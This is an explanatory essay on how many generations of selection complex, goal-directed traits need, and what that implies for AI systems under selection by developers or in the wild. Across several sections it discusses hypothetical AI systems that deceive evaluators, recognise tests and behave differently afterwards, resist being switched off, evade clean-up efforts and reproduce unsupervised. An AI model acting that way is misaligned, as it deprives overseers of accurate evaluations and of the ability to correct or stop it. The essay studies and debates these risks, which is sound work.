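# How Many Generations of Selection Complex Goal-Directed Traits Need, and What This Implies for Selection Among AI Systems

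## Selection, generations and complex traits

Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits. Biologists study it mainly in organisms, where it explains changes as small as the darkening of a moth's wings and structures as intricate as the eye. More recently, researchers have asked whether it will also shape artificial intelligence (AI) systems, since developers keep, copy and build on some systems and discard others. One worry is deception. Suppose systems that mislead their evaluators get better marks, so developers copy them more often. Does that copying produce deception in systems that had none, or only spread a tendency that some already had?

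Selection can spread an existing trait through a population in a handful of generations, but a new trait with many working parts usually takes far more. How soon selection could make AI systems deceptive therefore depends on what the systems can do at the start, how faithfully copying preserves those abilities, and how many rounds of selection follow.

### The conditions for selection and the Price equation

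*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Members of a population differ in form or behaviour (variation). These variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change. In a 1985 restatement, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection.

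Lewontin's conditions are deliberately general. He did not specify how traits must be inherited, so they can pass through culture as well as genes. He also did not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. AI systems can also meet the conditions if some deceive and others do not, deception affects which ones developers copy, and the copies behave like the originals.

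The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, turns these conditions into a quantity. The AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives its simplest form:

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Fitness here is the number of copies a variant leaves, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

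Suppose 10 of 100 AI systems deceive their evaluators. If the trait has a value of 1 in deceivers and 0 in honest systems, its average is 0.10. If each deceiver leaves two copies and each honest system leaves one, the next generation has 110 systems, 20 of them deceivers, and the average rises to 0.182. This rise of 0.082 equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is the average of their product (0.10 × 2/1.1, or 0.182) minus the product of their averages (1 × 0.10). If the twofold advantage persists, deceivers will make up 47 percent of the population after three generations and 99 percent after ten.

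If all 100 systems start out honest, the trait does not vary, so the covariance is zero no matter how much the evaluators would have rewarded a deceiver.

To see how a trait can appear at all, one needs the full equation, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives in this form:

Δz̄ = Σ(Δqᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(Δzᵢ)

The trait's average is z̄, and its value in variant i is zᵢ. Variant i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, and its descendants make up a share qᵢ′ of the next population, so Δqᵢ = qᵢ′ − qᵢ. Δzᵢ is the trait's value in variant i's descendants minus zᵢ. The sum containing Δqᵢ is the covariance again, and represents selection. The sum containing Δzᵢ covers all other changes between parent and offspring, such as those from mutation, faulty copying or deliberate redesign.

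This transmission term can outweigh selection. If half the copies of each deceiver are honest, it subtracts 0.091 from the average, more than the 0.082 that selection adds, and the share of deceivers falls from 10 percent to about 9 despite their twofold advantage. Deception can enter an honest population only through this term, and selection can then multiply it. Frank cautions that the equation alone cannot predict how a population changes over many rounds, because fitness and transmission may change too. The ten-generation forecast above works only because it assumes a constant advantage and perfect copying.

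*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides assumptions of this sort for AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Harris proves that both contributions rise to the highest values the systems can reach, provided that fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of leaving a line of exact copies. Harris assumes which deceptive strategies redesign can produce, and the theorem describes the long run without specifying a number of generations. The result is a reason to expect rewarded deception to grow where new designs produce it, but it does not provide an estimate of how soon they will.

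### Old variation and new mutation

Standing variation consists of the heritable differences already present when selection begins. A gardener who saves seed only from the sweetest tomatoes in a mixed bed is using it. If the plants are genetically identical, the gardener must wait for a mutation, a chance change in the genetic material, to make one plant sweeter before selecting for sweetness.

That wait can be short. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues copied RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a simple mixture of its building blocks and a copying enzyme. A single RNA molecule was enough to start the process. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, including one that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original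 would grow more than 40,000-fold within an hour.

A new trait can be dangerous without being complicated. One reader replied to Yudkowsky's essay with the example of microscopic machines that copy themselves until an internal circuit stops them. A single mutation that disables the circuit would cause runaway growth. The number of generations is a serious obstacle only when a trait needs several changes that must build on one another.

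### One-step and cumulative selection

Waves sort the pebbles on a beach by size. This is one-step selection, a single sorting of things that already exist, with nothing built on the result. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins (1986) contrasts it with cumulative selection, in which each round starts from the outcome of the last. In dog breeding, for example, people bred the dogs they preferred, new differences arose among the puppies, and repeated selection turned wolves into Pekinese and Saint Bernards.

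Repeated sorting alone does not make selection cumulative. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the example of gravel falling through a stack of progressively finer sieves. The finest sieve alone would give the same result as the whole stack, because no new variation appears between sieves.

Dawkins used a short computer program to show how much difference accumulating small improvements makes. Its target was the *Hamlet* line "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. A program that types 28 characters at random has about one chance in 10⁴⁰ per try of producing the line. Dawkins's program instead started with a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target, and repeated the process with that copy. In three runs it reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. Arthur makes a similar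 calculation for a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels, turned once a second. Guessing whole combinations would take about 10²⁵ years, while fixing each wheel as soon as it shows the right letter would take about ten minutes.

These figures make cumulative selection look more effective than it is in nature. Dawkins warned that natural selection has no distant target to compare each generation with. The program also rewards every correct letter immediately, but partial versions of a real trait may bring no benefit or do harm. Arthur illustrates the problem with a word puzzle. Changing HEAD into TAIL takes four steps if any string of letters is allowed. If every step must produce a real word, it takes five, by way of HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, and for some pairs of words there may be no path at all. The intermediate words correspond to partial versions of a complex trait, and how long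 the trait takes to evolve depends strongly on whether those versions are rewarded, neutral or harmful.

The source of new variation also matters. Mutations in organisms are blind, meaning that they arise regardless of whether they will help. Companies also compete, and the worst go bankrupt, but Yudkowsky argues that this produces little cumulative selection because a company's offshoots inherit only part of its character. On this account, people thought up most of the intricate features of companies, and bankruptcy only filters the results. Variation is designed when a person or an AI system proposes changes with some idea of what will help. Designed variation can introduce in one step a structure that blind mutation would have to build piece by piece, so a complex feature in a population under selection is not by itself evidence that selection built it.

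### Counting generations

A generation is one round of replacement in a population. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* (Czuppon and Traulsen, 2021) compares the two standard ways population geneticists model it. In the Wright–Fisher model, offspring replace the whole population at every time step, so each step is a generation. In the Moran model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, so generations overlap. By convention, a Moran generation is as many births as the population has members, or 100 births in a population of 100. The simulation study *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* follows this convention to make its results under the two models comparable.

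Yudkowsky generalizes this idea by counting generations as the sum of the fractions of the population that are newly created. If a tenth of a population is new each month, one generation takes ten months. Fast copying therefore does not guarantee many generations. Yudkowsky imagines self-copying machines that consume the Earth and then run out of material. Less than one more generation might pass between then and the death of the Sun, because almost no machines would die and make room for new ones.

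A laboratory experiment shows how far generations and calendar time can diverge. In *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution in microbial populations*, the experimenters moved a sample of each culture of *E. coli* bacteria into fresh medium every day, and the bacteria grew back to the same final number. Cultures diluted twofold needed one doubling to recover. Cultures diluted 8-fold needed three, 100-fold about 6.6, and 1,000-fold about ten. After 100 days on this schedule the least diluted cultures would be 100 generations old and the most diluted about 1,000. (For AI systems the count is harder still, since it is unclear whether the individual is a model, a running copy or a modified version.)

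### Complex, goal-directed and strategic traits

A complex trait works only when several heritable parts are present together. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the cuckoo chick throws out the host's young. Dawkins argues that a rudimentary version of such a trait can still be better than none, and so rejects the claim that each of these habits is useless without the rest and that all of them must have arisen at once. The finished trait may depend on all its parts even though earlier, cruder versions were useful with fewer.

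A goal-directed trait is a heritable disposition to adjust behaviour to reach the same end under varying conditions. This definition does not require consciousness. Dawkins compares a bat closing in on an insect to a guided missile closing in on an aircraft. In both, internal machinery corrects the course as the target moves. This correction makes the behaviour goal-directed, and an observer can test for it by changing the conditions.

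A strategic trait is a goal-directed trait that works by influencing or anticipating other agents, as deception and bargaining do. A trait can mislead other agents without being strategic. A polar bear's white coat hides it from seals, but the coat does not adjust to what the seals do. Similarly, an AI system that repeats one false statement to everybody because its training data contained the error misleads people without having a strategic trait. The trait would be strategic if the system gave the false answer only when it would pass an inspection, and changed its account when the inspector checked.

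*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* includes a simple measure of one ingredient, responsiveness to another player. Its simulated players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player's score is how often it cooperates after its opponent has cooperated, minus how often it cooperates after its opponent has defected. A player that always defects scores zero, and one that copies its opponent's last move scores one. A high score shows that the player responds to its opponent, but a player can get one by following a fixed rule, without forecasting what the opponent will do next.

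A thermostat switches the heating on and off so that a room returns to the same temperature whether the weather is cold or mild. This behaviour is goal-directed and requires a sensor, a switch and a setting to work together. It is a goal-directed *trait* only if it is inherited. A single thermostat leaves no offspring, but a manufacturer that copies and modifies its best-selling design provides a form of heredity. The thermostat is not strategic in either case, because it is responding to a room and not to another agent.

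A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short runs broken by random turns. Its receptors in effect compare the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. The cell turns less often while the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar from wherever it starts. This behaviour requires the receptors, the signalling proteins and the motor that drives the cell's tail-like filaments, all of which are heritable. It is therefore a complex, goal-directed trait, but not a strategic one, because sugar does not respond to the bacterium's plans.

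A chess program that searches through its opponent's possible replies meets all three definitions. It pursues checkmate against many defences, relies on several parts of its code together, and chooses moves by anticipating another player. A copy of the program's file has exactly the same disposition. A program that only recited a memorised list of moves would fail the test as soon as the opponent played something unexpected.

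Evidence from organisms can bear on AI systems because Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, whatever it is made of. But the comparison may fail because, as Harris stresses, genetic mutations are small and random, whereas an AI system may design its next generation to have little in common with it.

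## The view that new drives need thousands of generations

Evolution gave animals a will to survive, and some writers argue that AI systems cannot acquire one without a comparably long history. The philosopher Maarten Boudry states this view most directly. Greater intelligence does not automatically bring a desire for self-preservation or dominance, Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). Unless developers program such a desire in, it can only "arise from thousands of generations of blind selection". Selection is blind in this sense when no foresighted agent decides which variants reproduce. (Blind variation is a separate matter, since it concerns how the variants arise.)

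Boudry's main example is the chess computer. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and programs that easily beat the best grandmasters are no harder to control than weak ones. So ability can increase greatly without a desire to dominate. The example is little evidence of how long such a desire would take to evolve where selection favored it, because a chess program does not win more games by resisting its operators.

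The claim is about drives, which are a narrower class than goal-directed traits. Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes two meanings of "goal": the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and serve a self the creatures are disposed to preserve, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, which have no such self. On this account, a chess program has a strategic trait but no drive. An AI system could therefore plan, bargain and mislead without being a counterexample to the claim, provided it did not do so for the sake of its own survival.

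### Thousands or millions

Boudry's figure varies from thousands of generations to millions. *What Does AI Want?* puts the requirement at "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction", and also warns of what self-replicating machinery can do after "a few million generations". Boudry gives no source or calculation for either figure. The difference is large enough to change the practical conclusion, because at one generation a day, 3,000 generations would take about eight years and 3 million would take more than 8,000 years.

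The closest Boudry comes to evidence is a comparison with SARS-CoV-2. The virus's ancestors had been under selection for infectiousness in bats and other animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems. But a trait can evolve in less time than its lineage has existed. Boudry also says that the virus was only a few mutations away from a replicator that was already successful in the wild. A population that starts close to a dangerous trait may need very few generations to reach it, so the number AI systems would need depends on where they start.

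### Darwinian spaces

The argument about blindness comes from an earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), which responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks had argued that competition between developers satisfies Lewontin's three conditions and will therefore favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich do not dispute that AI development can satisfy the conditions. They object that the conditions do not specify where variants come from or who or what decides which of them reproduce, and that a prediction of selfishness depends on both.

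The framework comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully its members replicate, how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next, and how far success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Most animal populations are close to paradigm cases. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce but do not mutate.

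Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs greatly from paradigmatic cases of natural selection. AI developers borrow ideas from many competitors at once, whereas animals inherit from one or two parents. Engineers can also replace a whole design, while genetic changes are mostly small. Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Such agents can affect both variation and selection, but selection gets more weight in their account because even random variants will evolve towards whatever an intelligent selector prefers.

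Selfishness is common in nature because, in almost any wild environment, an animal that protects itself and secures resources leaves more offspring. In the Price equation, this means selfishness has a positive covariance with relative fitness. If developers discard AI systems that behave selfishly, the covariance is negative and selection makes the trait rarer. A large number of generations is then no cause for alarm, because even a million rounds of effective selection against selfishness would not produce it.

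### The analogy with domestication

Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dog breeders, for instance, killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, which produced docile breeds. AI systems are domesticated by the same criterion, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that competed in the wild.

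A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Some breeders selected fighting dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The analogy implies only that the outcome follows the breeder's wishes. As Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

Several objections concern how much control developers have. One is that nobody is in charge when thousands of companies, hobbyists and users copy and modify models. Boudry replies that countless people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan too. Another objection is that developers do not understand the inner workings of their systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders did not understand genetics either, though they concede that breeding in ignorance sometimes went wrong, as when potato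 varieties turned poisonous. A third objection is that market competition rewards cutting corners. They reply that aviation became safer under competition because passengers and regulators punished accidents.

These replies show that selection by people can work without central planning or deep understanding, but not that people get only the traits they want. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a chosen result, from unconscious selection, in which they change a population without meaning to. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* reports that Darwin found unconscious selection had played a fundamental part in domestication, because natural selection inevitably continues in environments that people create.

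Deception is the hardest case for the analogy because it interferes with the selector's judgement. A breeder can see that a dog is aggressive when it bites, but a deceptive AI system may look honest to its developers. Boudry and Friederich consider a selfish system that hides its motives to avoid being discarded. They object that this scenario is nearly circular, since it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that a truly Darwinian version would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing the trend and selecting against it. This requirement is partly a matter of definition, because they do not count deception that arises without such a build-up as Darwinian. They say explicitly that they have not ruled out that kind of deception.

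In Harris's model, people control reproduction, but deception still spreads because evaluators favour designs that mislead them. The model avoids the charge of circularity because no system needs a selfish motive beforehand. If the model is right, human control is reassuring only to the extent that people can detect the traits they mean to reject. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of on human judgement.

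### AI systems that reproduce unsupervised

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, the systems would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They expect many generations of this competition to produce systems with animal-like agency that might seek dominance and resist being switched off, but they do not say how many generations it would take. They also do not think escape would make blind selection certain, since a sufficiently intelligent system might plan its own successors.

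Boudry considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Attempts to eradicate feral systems would favour those best at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He nevertheless expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. He condensed this case into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (*PNAS*, July 2026). In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) counter that deception, whether it came from evolution or from training, could help AI systems go feral.

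The evidence from biology is only partly reassuring. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive in the wild, yet domesticated species have often established themselves there. Feral populations also keep many of the traits they were bred for. One reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. By the same reasoning, feral AI systems would start with whatever dispositions their developers had left in them, good or bad.

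### Why complex adaptations need many rounds

Boudry and Friederich do not explain why blind selection should need so many generations. The best explanation on this side of the debate is older. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky lists conditions under which selection becomes strong enough to build complex adaptations:

- entities replicate;
- their characteristics vary substantially;
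- their rates of reproduction vary substantially;
- the characteristics stay correlated with reproduction;
- offspring inherit the characteristics faithfully over many generations;
- new members often replace a large part of the population;
- all of this continues through many rounds.

Yudkowsky presents the list as sufficient for complex adaptation and does not prove that every item is necessary. The case against corporations evolving this way rests mainly on inheritance. Much of a company's character comes from its leading executives, who cannot be copied into an offshoot. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations, because later copying has blurred the effects of any earlier selection. For example, if each offshoot keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth remains after four generations.

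DNA has a far lower error rate, about one error per 100 million bases (its chemical letters) in each generation. A gene of 1,000 bases has more than a 99 percent chance of surviving unchanged for 768 generations, which is how long Yudkowsky estimates a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes to spread. A second gene that works only alongside the first can then begin to spread. On this view, complex traits evolve slowly because selection has to establish their parts one after another.

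Yudkowsky also compares how much information selection and design contribute. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of eight designs takes three bits. A market that bankrupts seven out of eight companies also supplies three bits. An elaborate corporate structure may take hundreds of bits to specify. Yudkowsky concludes that people supply nearly all of these bits, through designed changes that each contribute perhaps a thousand bits, and that bankruptcy adds a few.

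An AI model's file can be copied exactly, so the blurring that occurs in corporations need not occur between copies, though it could occur between a model and a successor that developers train from scratch. The comparison of bits suggests that market competition alone would do little to build complex traits in AI systems. But it also implies that a complex trait can arise in a single generation if some other process supplies the information.

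*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this contrast mathematically. Individuals in the model inherit a probability of choosing one of two actions, and the environment determines which action allows them to reproduce. Lo and Zhao count how many generations it takes after an environmental change for the population's lost growth to fall below a set threshold. If inherited behaviour is fixed, this can take arbitrarily long when the best-adapted individuals are rare at the start. If individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, the number of generations no longer depends on how rare the best-adapted individuals were. Adaptation is faster still if individuals also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, as long as learning is effective enough. The model represents behaviour as a single number, so its results cannot be used to estimate how long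 a trait with many parts would take. They do show why a generation count based on blind selection need not apply to systems that learn or redesign themselves.

### What machine learning selects

Boudry's other route to a drive is direct programming, but most of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the system's numerical settings (its parameters) to reduce its errors. Whether training could supply a drive is therefore crucial.

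Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that selection among AI systems does not produce a drive for self-preservation by default. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to maintain themselves left no descendants. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures for task performance, and a system's own persistence is not part of the objective. Drexler adds that many AI applications combine several models for a short task and then dissolve, so there may be no lasting entity for selection to preserve.

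Drexler's claim is weaker than Boudry's. He grants that language models learn patterns of self-preservation and power-seeking from human writing and can reproduce them when the context calls for it. In a footnote he lists other sources of self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), designs that maintain persistent goals, and economic pressure on AI systems and the companies around them. He regards these risks as contingent and correctable. But none of them requires thousands of generations of blind selection, so self-preserving behaviour can arise without being programmed or blindly evolved, even if drives in Boudry's stronger sense could not.

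In August 2026 the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made a related argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Natural selection has built organisms' values around their constant need to maintain themselves to stay alive, whereas technologies survive by being useful to people. He concludes that nothing in the pressures on AI systems would make them desire power, and that those pressures instead favour submissive systems that flatter their users. Such systems may still mislead users without any wish to survive, because users find a system useful when it tells them what they want to hear.

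Heylighen and Drexler also disagree about whether training works like evolution. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of evolution's trial and error, in which successful responses survive and unsuccessful ones die out. Drexler considers gradient descent fundamentally different, because even failed intermediate states carry information into the next update, while a failed organism contributes nothing. If Heylighen is right, a single training run could contain thousands of rounds of selection, but those rounds would favour whatever responses earned reward, whether or not they helped the system survive.

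### Claims about generations and claims about selectors

Boudry's figure of thousands or millions of generations is an empirical claim, and so is Yudkowsky's view that complex adaptation by selection takes many rounds of faithful inheritance. Researchers can test both by letting populations evolve and counting the generations until new complex traits appear. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) makes the related empirical claim that AI systems largely lack the large populations, regular supply of new variation and generational turnover that natural selection normally relies on.

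The domestication argument and Heylighen's argument from usefulness are about who selects AI systems and what they reward, so evidence for or against them has to come from how developers, users and markets behave. Drexler's main premise is about what selection acts on, and it would matter even if AI systems went through millions of generations.

These claims can be wrong independently of each other. If a strategic trait evolved from scratch in fifty generations of blind selection, Boudry's figure would be wrong for that kind of trait, but developers might still be able to breed AI systems for honesty. Even if blind selection needed a million generations to build a deceptive system, developers could spread deception within a few rounds by rewarding models that had already learned it in training.

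## The view that selection could soon build new strategic traits in AI

Even if complex strategic traits need thousands or millions of generations to evolve, they could appear in AI systems soon if generations are short enough. Dan Hendrycks, whose argument Boudry and Friederich set out to answer, wrote in 2023 that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, raised a further concern in the journal *PNAS*, that AI systems could also change far more in each generation than organisms do.

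### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A cuckoo is selfish by this definition, and an AI system could be too, even without a drive in Boudry's sense.

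Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because companies, armies and private users want them for different jobs. They will resemble earlier systems because developers copy, adjust and imitate what already works. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments. Some systems will spread faster than others because users adopt some and drop others.

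Hendrycks relies on competition between developers to explain which traits would spread once the conditions for selection are met. Suppose one company instructs its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival instructs its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can, and can also profit from undetected crimes. If they earn more, other companies will copy them. Hendrycks expects a similar advantage for systems that seem more useful than they are, and for systems so embedded in daily operations that their owners hesitate to switch them off.

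The example works only while the gains from breaking the law exceed the expected penalties. Better detection or larger fines could make the covariance between lawbreaking and fitness negative, as Boudry and Friederich say happened with carelessness in aviation. The example also starts with both kinds of agent in use. People wrote the two instructions, and competition only changes how many agents follow each.

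Hendrycks doubts that people could breed selfishness out of AI systems. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he notes that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because would-be offenders hold back when they expect to be caught. Volkswagen similarly used software that lowered its cars' emissions only during official tests. An AI system that recognised tests could pass them and behave selfishly afterwards. This argument explains how deception could survive selection against it, but it doesn't explain how selection would build the ability to recognise a test.

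### Hendrycks's claims about speed

In Hendrycks's scenario, AI systems take over the design of their successors and edit their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Changes that take a species thousands of years could then take one year. A million generations in 80 years would require one every 42 minutes, and a billion would require one every 2.5 seconds. Copying and editing a file can be that quick, but training a large model from scratch cannot, so the estimate assumes that AI systems evolve mainly through edits to existing ones.

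A generation can also take longer than an edit. If edited copies replace a tenth of the population every hour, a generation takes about ten hours, so about 880 pass in a year. Selection may be even slower, because it cannot favour a trait until the trait has affected which systems people copy. If a company needs a month to find out which of its AI sales agents earn the most, it can complete only twelve rounds of selection a year, however quickly it can edit the agents.

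Copying fidelity is a more serious difficulty. Hendrycks holds that selection applies as long as each version resembles the one before it, even if the population changes radically within a year. Such resemblance satisfies Lewontin's condition of heredity, but Yudkowsky's list requires faithful inheritance. Systems that rewrite themselves thoroughly at every step might go through many generations yet accumulate few of the changes that selection favors.

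Hendrycks does not estimate how many generations selection would need to build deception or any other strategic trait. He treats the strength of selection as the open question, and expects selection to be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely or face intense competition.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think the arrival of such systems may matter more than that of human-level intelligence, because an organism can exploit a more intelligent one without being intelligent itself. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help the virus spread.

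In what proponents of this view call breeder scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, includes several of their examples. Researchers have improved prompts for language models through repeated variation and selection. In the AutoML-Zero project, researchers started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

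In ecosystem scenarios, variants multiply if they obtain computing resources, avoid deletion or otherwise do well in an open environment, without anyone setting a selection criterion. An early example is Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved.

These scenarios correspond to what Boudry calls domestication and going feral. Both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario is more dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. Müller and colleagues believe some current techniques are "edging closer" to it, while Boudry points out that people still set the tests in one of their main examples, a self-modifying coding system called the Darwin Gödel Machine.

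Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot apply the distinction without a way to measure it. They propose checking each AI deployment for five properties:

- it can create new instances on its own;
- changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later instances;
- it has some means of producing variants;
- rewards, market performance or other pressures select among them;
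- it has access to outside resources, such as cloud computing.

A deployment with all five could undergo selection without human help. Whether it could evolve a complex trait would still depend on how faithfully its changes persisted and for how many rounds.

### Why fewer generations might be enough

Müller and colleagues describe several ways in which AI systems could evolve further than organisms even in the same number of generations. One is that AI systems can inherit acquired traits, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. A pianist's children have to learn the piano themselves, but if an AI agent discovers a better way to negotiate and saves it in a memory file or its parameters, every later copy starts with it.

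This improvement enters the Price equation through the transmission term, so the average can rise even if all systems leave the same number of copies. If an agent learns ten techniques during its working life and passes them all on, its successors have ten new techniques after one generation. Under blind selection, the same gain would require ten heritable changes to arise and spread.

Estep applies the same comparison to pre-training, in which a language model learns from a large body of human text. A pre-trained model starts with ways of communicating that people learned during their lives. On this view, the first generation of AI systems to face selection already has a large inheritance.

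AI systems can also borrow ready-made components, as bacteria do when they pick up a resistance gene from another lineage. These components can come from public code, merged models or adapters (small sets of added parameters that change a model's behaviour). Suppose a trait has four parts, each taking 50 generations to arise and spread. A lineage that builds them one after another needs 200 generations. Four lineages that build one part each and then pool them need little more than 50, and a lineage that finds all four in a public library might need only one. Borrowing saves generations only if the parts still work after the transfer and are either useful separately or kept by somebody for another reason.

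Design could do the most to reduce the number of rounds of selection a trait needs. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful random mutations. Suppose a trait needs three changes that are useless separately, and each occurs by chance in one copy in a thousand. All three will occur together in about one copy in a billion. A designer who understands why the trait needs them can make all three in the next copy. If the designer cannot predict what will work, they must test variants, which takes more rounds.

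Each of these mechanisms reduces the number of generations needed, because learning, an existing library or a designer supplies the new structure and selection affects how widely it spreads. The time bacteria need to evolve a complex trait may therefore be a poor guide to how soon one could appear in AI systems.

### Objections to the domestication analogy

Müller and colleagues think Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domesticated animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders changed animals' coat colour or the taste of their milk, which made no difference to whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which narrows the gap in ability between people and AI that control depends on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects this to make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to do so.

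Boudry answers that greater capacity does not bring a desire to dominate or escape, and again cites chess computers. His answer addresses how likely an AI is to deceive, but not its ability to do so. Selection for capacity could make a hostile system much harder to stop, even though it would not explain why the system became hostile. The contrast with animals is also too sharp, because breeders did select for tameness, which affects control.

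Another objection concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can copy and modify them. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour whichever version keeps users engaged, and criminals may favour one that evades filters. Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that such varied preferences make AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as breeders with different aims produced many kinds of dog. Where people select for harmful traits, he attributes the harm to their intentions rather than to blind evolution, as with tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes.

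Selection works the same way whatever the selectors intend, though their intentions matter for deciding whom to regulate. If fraudsters copy whichever model fools the most victims, deception covaries positively with fitness among the models they use. Boudry's point about variety is also more convincing for the typical AI system than for the worst ones, since a few lineages bred for evasion could do great harm even if the rest stayed docile.

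Müller and colleagues also warn, and Boudry accepts, that imperfect containment selects for evasion. Suppose 100 of a million uncontrolled AI systems can evade a clean-up that deletes 99 percent of the others. The evaders make up about 1 percent of the survivors after one clean-up, half after two, and 99 percent after three. If none of the million can evade it, three clean-ups leave about one system, which survived by luck. In that case, containment favours evasion only if a surviving system acquires the ability between clean-ups.

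Boudry supports his forecast of a long arms race by noting that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He grants that prehistoric humans were an exception when they wiped out many large animals, but replies that feral AI systems would face well-behaved AI systems, not just less intelligent prey. His reply depends on the defending systems remaining both capable and trustworthy, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

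### The reply of July 2026

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues put less weight on how likely uncontrolled evolution is than on how bad it could be. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want action based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They do not estimate how many generations or years such evolution would take, and they concede that evolvable AI systems "may just be at the first steps".

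Boudry responds that precaution can also do harm. He cites the deaths from air pollution that followed when opposition to nuclear energy kept fossil fuels in use. But he allows that a narrower principle against catastrophe may be reasonable when the possible damage is extreme and irreversible.

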